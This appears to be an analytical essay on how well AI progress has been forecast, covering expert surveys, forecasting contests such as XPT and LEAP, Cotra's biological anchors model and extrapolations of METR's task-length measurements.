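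The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on how the question is asked. Respondents asked to name the year when HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040. When respondents were instead given years and asked how likely HLMI was by then, the 50% point was 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations into a single curve, using the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. The curve reaches 50% in 2073, which is 26 years later than the same survey's headline date. He has little confidence that the median is the better way to combine the curves. His case for using both questions is stronger, because he found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the later date from the question on occupations.

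The researchers' answers shift by decades depending on how the question is worded, so most of them probably had no date in mind and worked one out while filling in the form. It is therefore an overstatement to say that "AI researchers believe HLMI will arrive in 2047."

AI researchers also disagree with one another about when machines will be able to do all human work. Asked how likely this is by 2048, for either all tasks or all occupations, the middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 60%. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near 0% and another near 100%, so hardly anyone gave an answer close to the average. Respondents underestimate this disagreement. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

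The changes between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps the wording of its questions almost constant. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, however respondents interpreted the questions. For the dates themselves, Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on his combined curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That 55-year range is wide enough for other evidence, such as a trend line, to change the forecast substantially.

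### How the 2016 forecasts scored

It is too early to score the long-range forecasts, but some of the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech and writing a top-forty song, have come due. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) checked which tasks AI had done by February 2023. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it in less than a year, so he allowed a year for that and scored the forecasts at 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, and estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about 9.

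| Forecast for the 32 tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' median answers | 0.19 |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.21 |
| 28% for every task | 0.22 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer or further away | 0.26–0.27 |
| The researchers' answers, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well, and on the overall pace they clearly did. The 28% row, which is not his, tests whether they could tell which tasks were easier. It gives every task the same probability, 9 in 32, like a forecaster who got the total about right but couldn't tell the tasks apart. The researchers beat that forecaster by only 12%. They beat the shuffled answers by much more, but those are a weak comparison because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks.

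Levermore's rounding also makes the researchers' dates look too accurate in the comparison with shifted dates. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance at 3 years and 50% at 10 years, he counts it as 10% at 5.5 years. A task with a 50% chance at 5 years counts as 50%, but if its date moves to 6 years, it drops to 10%, and its penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.81 if AI has done the task. Most of the tasks had a probability at the 5-year mark, so a small delay can change the score a lot. The table is therefore weak evidence that the researchers' dates were right to within a factor of 1.5.

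Levermore lists several other caveats:

- He counted only achievements that laboratories had made public, so he may have missed some.
- Some of his judgements were subjective. His 90% range for the number of tasks done runs from 7 to 15.
- His rounding makes the researchers look worse than they were. Without it, their score might be 0.17 or 0.18.
- Only eight tasks had a probability of 50% or more, which is too few to judge calibration.
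- He scored only the respondents who named years, and left out those who gave probabilities for fixed years.
- Accuracy over five years may say little about accuracy over fifty.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025. The two groups' long-range forecasts can't both be right, but their scores on the 2025 questions don't show which is.

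### Language came early and robots came late

The researchers' forecasts about language models were much worse. The 2022 respondents expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. The 2023 respondents moved this to 2025, though AI could already do it. They also expected machines to be able to wire a new house five years before they could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, but machines proved such theorems first.

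AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years, judged past predictions more harshly than Levermore did. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that the panel concluded few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. The panel names software, mathematics and the creative industries as fields people had believed were beyond AI's reach. This conclusion is a general impression, and the panel did not score anyone's forecasts.

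Both verdicts can be right, because errors in opposite directions cancel in a total. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 16 language tasks and 16 physical tasks, and AI then does 8 of the language tasks and 2 of the physical ones. She expected 9.6 successes and saw 10, and her Brier score is a respectable 0.215. But her 30% was far too low for the language tasks, half of which AI did, and far too high for the physical tasks, of which it did only an eighth.

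The dates also affect how to read Levermore's scoring. He scored forecasts from 2016, when hardly anyone had a reason to expect large language models, and stopped counting in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out. The 2022 respondents had seen GPT-3, so their errors are harder to excuse. The ten-year forecasts from 2016 came due this year, so a fuller scoring is now possible.

How much the error on language should count depends on what one wants to forecast. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, including plumbing and surgery, so slow progress in robotics is a good reason to forecast a late date. But AI research consists largely of reading, programming and mathematics, so the survey dates for when AI will be able to do most of it are probably too late.

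### Is scaling enough?

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that asked how likely scaling up current AI approaches was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of the 475 respondents, who were mostly academics, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

The question behind this figure did not mention a date, although sceptics quote the figure as evidence that general AI is far away. A researcher can think that scaling will fall short and also expect someone to find the missing idea soon. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. The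 poll is too small to show much about researchers in general.

The AAAI question would also be hard to score, because respondents could disagree about whether reinforcement learning was a "current approach" in early 2025.

The respondents were judging what an approach could become with far more computing power, the kind of judgement Minsky and Papert got wrong. Most academics also cannot run the largest experiments, so they have little direct evidence. These are reasons to give the 76% less weight than its size suggests. But Sutskever and LeCun have similar doubts, and neither is prejudiced against neural networks. The survey is good evidence that most academic researchers reject the strong scaling hypothesis, but it is little help in predicting when general AI will arrive.

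### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts defines an expert as someone who has published at one of its chosen venues, which leaves out many of the people who build the largest systems. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because their employers now publish less at those venues. These staff see new models months before anyone else, so including more of them would probably make the survey's forecast dates earlier. It would also add respondents with a financial stake in the outcome.

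The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so they had started in about 2018, when deep learning already dominated the field. The 2022 respondents' underestimates of progress in language models are therefore better evidence of how these researchers forecast than the mistakes of 1969 or 2008.

Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses, since they know the technology and have watched it progress. They also note that their respondents are experts in AI research but have no known special skill at forecasting. Knowing how a system works helps with questions such as whether a known fault has an easy fix, but it helps less with predicting dates, which depend on money and hardware.

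The respondents' views on what drives AI progress support this. AI Impacts asked them how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with only half as much of each of five inputs. They thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen less, and least if researchers had done less work or algorithms had improved less. Many answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misread the question. Still, by their own estimate, AI progress has depended most on something that few of them work on. A specialist in training methods has no special knowledge of chip prices or of how much investors will spend on data centres.

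People get better at forecasting when they learn how their earlier forecasts turned out. An AI researcher learns within days or weeks whether an experiment worked, but rarely learns whether a date given in a survey was accurate. AI Impacts collects survey answers anonymously, so nobody can identify the respondents who did well in 2016 and give their later forecasts more weight.

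## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

Contests avoid the problem of anonymity because the organisers know who made each forecast and can score each forecaster. The answers are also known within a few years. Most of the questions about AI concern benchmarks, the sets of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays its users for accurate predictions, on four AI benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, which consists of competition problems that need a worked-out answer, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other two test whether a program can recognise actions in short videos and whether it can recognise pictures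 altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years, giving a range as well as a best guess. The prizes came to only about $20 per person per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

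The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more about one time in twenty. They weren't independent, since MATH and MMLU both depend on language models, so these misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two independent misses would be.

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd expected 52% by 2025. Models nearly reached that level in 2022, three years early. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's range for 2026.

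The crowd missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Forecasters could hardly have known the day of publication, but they could have allowed for a jump. The crowd's mistake was giving a range too narrow to include one. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, though at least one skilled participant said he had not reached the limit on MATH.

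In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with other people's. By June 2023, the best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score to 86.4%, at the 66th. The combined forecast of users of the website Metaculus was slightly better than his. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU.

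On MMLU, the crowd seems to have overlooked what was already possible. Its July 2022 median forecast for the next summer was 72.5%, but Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. That calculation requires some knowledge of the field. Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning about MATH had been right. He had listed likely sources of improvement and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18, which he estimated came mostly from sources on his list, though he had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data.

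Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts in a larger tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He was one of the contestants, and he based the ranking on two benchmarks. The tournament's participants had not forecast 2023, so he judged their forecasts for 2024 against what Metaculus was then predicting for 2024. Metaculus is not an obvious standard for this, because an analysis mentioned by Open Philanthropy (2023) found that Metaculus's Brier score was worse on a set of AI questions than on its questions in general.

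A year earlier, Steinhardt had believed that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. He now attributes the difference partly to effort, since his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the tournament's experts wrote down numbers with a little money at stake. Experts who agree to enter a contest may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

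### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

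| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If these figures are the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50%, and only one in ten would be below 10%. Three of the superforecasters' four figures were below 10%. During the tournament, one participant warned the others not to underestimate progress, citing Steinhardt's first results. The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts once they took account of Minerva, which they had at first overlooked, but not by enough.

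If the four questions were independent, multiplying their ratios (21.4/9.3, 25/7.2 and so on) would show that the experts gave the whole set of results about 65 times as much probability as the other forecasters did. But all four questions depended on the progress of language models. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio shrinks to about 5, which is still a clear advantage for the experts on AI.

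The advantage disappeared over the full set of 38 questions. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and the gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Climate technology was one area where the experts did worse.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
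|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which did not. The AI experts may have understood language models better, as Steinhardt's MMLU calculation suggests, or experts may simply be hopeful about whatever they work on. The tournament results fit both explanations, and the second would weaken the case for giving AI experts extra weight because of their XPT scores.

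The participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat either standard baseline, no change or trend extrapolation. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. For example, if no nuclear weapon kills people before 2025, a rule that forecasts 0% gets a perfect Brier score, while someone who sensibly forecasts 2% scores slightly worse. No change was clearly a bad forecast for MATH, so that baseline must have made up for it on other questions. An overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions, and a contest made up entirely of AI benchmarks would have produced a different ranking.

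Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. So for the average question, combining several answers mattered much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Even the combined forecasts did not beat the trend line, and there was only weak evidence that they beat a forecast of no change. Combining forecasts also cannot remove an error that most participants share, and on AI nearly all of them erred in the same direction.

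The Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about long-term dangers to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and the risks they gave for 2100, from AI or anything else, were all close to zero. Forecasting skill could still be useful over long periods, because thirty-eight questions measure an individual's skill only roughly, and a noisy measure weakens any correlation. But for now, the accurate forecasters do not agree with one another about the long term any more than the inaccurate ones do, so their records can't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

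The next test of the two groups is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will get a very poor log score on that question.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest drew a very different group, 421 forecasters who came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. They predicted where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of these had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. If expecting fast progress makes people better forecasters, this group should have done well.

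On benchmarks it did. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3, a model announced at about the time of the survey.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
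| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

The forecasters were also almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median forecaster expected little more than half of the actual gain. Some had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on it for fear of scrutiny. Forecasting a benchmark record partly means predicting what companies will choose to test and announce. The RE-Bench figure has a related weakness, because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and two strong rivals had not been tested. The true best score may well have been higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

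The group did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. At the time, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical for several kinds of danger. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three rose, giving the median forecasts a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

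The AI Digest group predicted one year ahead and had just seen o3, while the XPT's participants predicted two or three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed. The benchmark results therefore don't show that believers in fast progress forecast better than the XPT's participants.

In a fairer comparison, within the survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the others but were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Epoch AI suggests that a benchmark can fail to separate the two camps because they interpret its scores differently. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is decades away, differ largely over how far benchmark scores reflect progress towards it. Forecasters can therefore predict the same score for next year and still disagree by 20 years about when general AI will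 arrive.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and will run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) describes monthly surveys that record numerical forecasts from the same people each time. At the start, the panel had about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the general public.

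Forecasts have so far differed little between groups of experts. The Institute compared the forecasts of its four expert groups on the first three months' questions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the AI industry. Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, but where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

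Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hardest level of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, about five years ahead of the forecast.

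The miss is real but less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so one lucky solution adds almost 7 percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one, three different problems in all, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The question is also scored on the best result by any model, and the organisers occasionally change the problems, which gives many chances over the years for an unusually good result. Still, the record kept rising, and Todd puts it at 53% by the end of 2025, well above what one or two lucky solutions could explain.

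The panel's early misses are biased towards underestimates of AI progress, because a forecast that is too slow can be proved wrong sooner than one that is too fast. Suppose the panel forecasts that AI will reach ten milestones in 2030, and half arrive in 2026 and the rest in 2034. By the end of 2026, five forecasts have proved too slow, but the other five cannot be proved wrong until the end of 2030. Scoring the panel before then would show only underestimates, even though its errors were evenly balanced. Questions that resolve on a fixed date avoid this bias. One such question was what share of work tasks would be done with AI's help at the end of 2025. According to Todd, most forecasters expected 4%, and the actual share was 5.7%. This was also an underestimate, but a much smaller one than on LiveCodeBench Pro.

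The forecasts for the end of 2026 will also resolve on a fixed date, though AI has already passed some of them, including the median forecasts of how long a software task it can complete. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem outside the panel, where a mid-January forecast of task length looked too conservative by early March. It also discusses a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Its author first thought this prediction had failed but found the case less clear on a closer look, so scoring early can make a forecaster look worse as well as better.

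### When the panel expects general AI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about general AI, using the definition based on non-physical work and a future vote of the panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

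People are likely to quote 2050 as the year by which experts give general AI a 50% chance, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the vote never goes that way this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on such a vote reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines separate medians.

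Either date is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which gave 2042 for HLMI. LEAP's target should be easier to reach, since it leaves out physical jobs and allows AI to cost more than people, yet its date is later. LEAP includes many people who aren't AI researchers, and waiting for a panel to agree might add some years, but question wording may also matter.

In 2022 the superforecasters were much more doubtful than the experts that general AI would exist by 2030. Four years later, their median date is three years earlier than the experts'. They also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by more than the experts did between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The people and questions differed from those in 2022, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with superforecasters having started out too sceptical and corrected themselves since.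 A weight based on the XPT alone would not account for this possible correction.

### A disputed question

People misunderstood one of LEAP's most quoted results. In the first survey, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

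Those are different quantities, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with a series of examples. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

An expert who held the same opinion of the panel and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. A different opinion of the panel would imply a different probability, so nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from the published figure. Some panellists probably answered the simpler question anyway, and at least one superforecaster has admitted doing so.

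The Institute corrected its wording but defended the question. It argued that a panel's vote can be checked in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", and that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. Both points are fair. titotal would have asked for the probability directly and added a second question that could be scored, which seems better than asking only one of them.

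Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also argues in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Because the survey had no option for less progress, panellists might treat this scenario as the minimum and raise all their answers. One of the report's authors replied that the phrase "best matching" covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

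The worry about anchoring is reasonable, and only a second version of the question could show how large the effect was. But apart from its household robots, the slow scenario looks less ambitious now than in November 2025. In that scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, yet by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

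In an October 2026 review, Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that experts had come closer but still underestimated it. He found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

Todd had also joined the LEAP panel, and he assessed his own forecasts in the same way. Of his rough March 2025 projections for the end of 2026, he counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. Of the five formal panel forecasts he discusses, three were within his range and two were much too slow. One of those two was for LiveCodeBench Pro, where he expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did.

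He gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to other people. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also treated gains at low scores as additive. Early on, a benchmark score tends to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. The LEAP experts' forecast of 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro seems too cautious in a similar way. It allowed for one doubling of the best models' 7%, and GPT-5.2 alone achieved more than two.

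Todd's ranking places experts and superforecasters in the same order as the XPT, but some recent results do not fit it. On the panel's spring 2026 questions about task length, the superforecasters predicted slightly longer tasks for the end of the year than the experts did, and gave an earlier date for eight-hour tasks. The ranking may describe 2022 to 2025 better than the present.

Todd also chose the questions, and most of them measure things that rose very fast, such as benchmark scores, mathematical results and company revenue. Forecasters who expect little change will always come last on such a list. He notes that he and most others were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, but this hardly affects his overall verdict. The company leaders' place at the top is the least secure part of the ranking, because Todd relied on their public statements instead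 of answers to the panel's questions. These statements often gave no probability, and he had to decide what each one meant and when it had come true.

The panel's own questions will provide a less selective test, because the Institute chose them before anyone knew which measures would change quickly. The questions that resolve at the end of December 2026 cover benchmark scores, the share of newly qualified people among technology companies' new employees, the value of AI companies per employee and the capacity of large data centres.

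## Forecasts made by extending trends in computing power and task length

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat a rule that simply extends past trends. Forecasters who want to give recent progress more weight than expert opinion usually use such a rule. The best-known forecasts of general AI made this way extend trends in either the computing power developers can afford or the length of tasks AI can complete.

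### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, set a demanding target: AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model looks for the first year in which a developer can afford to train it:

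spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce that number as algorithms improve. Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three years.
3. Let computing get cheaper. She assumed that a dollar would buy twice as many operations every two and a half years.
4. Let spending rise. She assumed $1 billion for the largest training run by 2025, then a doubling every two years up to 1% of American GDP.

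Nobody had trained such a system, so she based the first step on six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. As Epoch AI explains, she reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six were far too low.

| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| A network about as powerful as the brain that gets feedback after seconds or minutes of work | 20% |
| The same network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
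| The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable strengths as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| All the operations a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| All the operations that animal brains performed during evolution | 10% |

The model's median date for training to become affordable was about 2050, with roughly a 10% chance by 2031. The system itself would come somewhat later.

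### Did biology constrain the date?

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computer programs use operations so differently that the number one needs is almost no guide to the number the other needs. He also complained that people, including Moravec, had been making biological estimates for decades, and that these estimates tended to place general AI about 30 years after they were made. *Bio Anchors* quotes his verdict: "It's never worked. It's never going to work."

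Yudkowsky wrote his objection as an imaginary dialogue, in which Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would also have given a date around 2050 if applied in earlier years. If so, the method did not simply add 30 years to the current date.

His first complaint is harder to answer. Cotra's raw estimate was about 10²⁴ operations for a human upbringing and about 10⁴¹ for evolution, a gap of 56 doublings. Her assumptions about algorithms, prices and spending add up to about 1.3 doublings a year, so crossing the gap would take 43 years. The biological estimates therefore left a range of several decades, and the date within that range depended mostly on the weights. One reader recalls replacing the inputs in her spreadsheet with ones that seemed more accurate and getting a median of about 2030.

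Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Her new median was about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She called the numbers rough and volatile. They do look rough, since they imply that the probability rises by an average of 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year until 2050.

### The input that was wrong

Scott Alexander looked back at the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scaling and the AI boom, and finds that her assumptions mostly held up better than her critics' did. But he no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible. In a reply to readers on the blog, he blames the late date on her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Only one study of the subject existed when she wrote, and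 she rounded its figure towards slower progress.

That study, by OpenAI researchers, found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. Suppose that in 2025 the largest affordable training run falls short of the requirement by a factor of ten million, or 23 doublings. Changing only the speed of algorithmic progress gives:

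| Algorithms halve the computing needed every | Total doublings per year | Training becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months (Cotra's range) | 1.3 | 2043 |
| 16 months (the 2020 study) | 1.65 | 2039 |
| 8 months (the later estimate) | 2.4 | 2035 |

The factor of ten million is only an example, but it shows why Alexander thinks taking the study at face value would still have produced a date that was too late.

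A reader offered a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have made a date around 2050 feel respectable. If so, Cotra would have responded to a faster rate of algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. The reader noted that her 2022 update changed about five inputs, which gave her room to do this, and that she attributed the update mostly to thinking and conversation, not to events. Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this explanation less. Nobody can test the suspicion directly, but it shows a weakness of models with many uncertain inputs, since modelers can see the result and adjust the inputs before they publish.

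Cotra's forecast could still prove correct. Her target would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and some people who know the field still expect that in the 2040s. Alexander compares her date with current opinion, which could also be wrong.

### Extending METR's time horizon

Cotra now works at METR, whose time horizon, measured in human working time, has largely replaced biology as the quantity to extend. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time it takes to grow from *H*₀ to *H* is

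months = *D* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀)

In May 2026 the longest measured horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours. Reaching 8 hours takes log₂(8 / 3.1), or about 1.37 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach 8 hours in 9.6 months, in late February 2027. If it doubles every four months, it would take 5.5 months, until late October 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower growth. Even if its median years refer to the end of the year, the experts' median of 2030 implies a doubling time of about 41 months, and the superforecasters' median of 2028 implies about 23 months. However, most of the survey period had passed before METR published the 3.1-hour result.

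On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published new METR measurements using longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The work-week threshold presumably refers to METR's usual 50% success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 7.3 hours at 80%, so AI is now close to the threshold the median expert expected it to reach in 2030. This conversion is rough, but it would have to be off by a very large factor for the 2030 date to be right.

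### Which part of the past to extend

The doubling time depends on the year in which the forecaster starts the trend. METR fitted its data from three starting years. The table extends each trend from the task length of 3.1 hours in May 2026.

| Data from | Doubling time | 8 hours at 80% | One working month (167 hours) at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | February 2027 | June 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | November 2026 | May 2028 |
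| 2024 | 89 days | September 2026 | October 2027 |

The choice changes the forecast date by five months for the nearer threshold and by 20 months for the further one. Using a long series makes forecasters less likely to mistake a brief spurt for a trend, but slower to notice a real change in pace.

When METR published its first results in early 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Over the 19 months to September 2026, doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 6.6 hours, and doubling every four months to about 27. The actual figure is around 40 hours, so the four-month assumption would have given the better forecast. In early 2025, however, the seven-month trend was based on six years of data, while the evidence for a faster pace covered little more than a year.

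The same results show that a trend line can look radical and still be too cautious. When the results appeared, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that they were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. In METR (2026), one of METR's main authors still counted the prediction of month-long tasks by 2030 among the paper's most important results. Only two more doublings would take task length from 40 hours to a working month.

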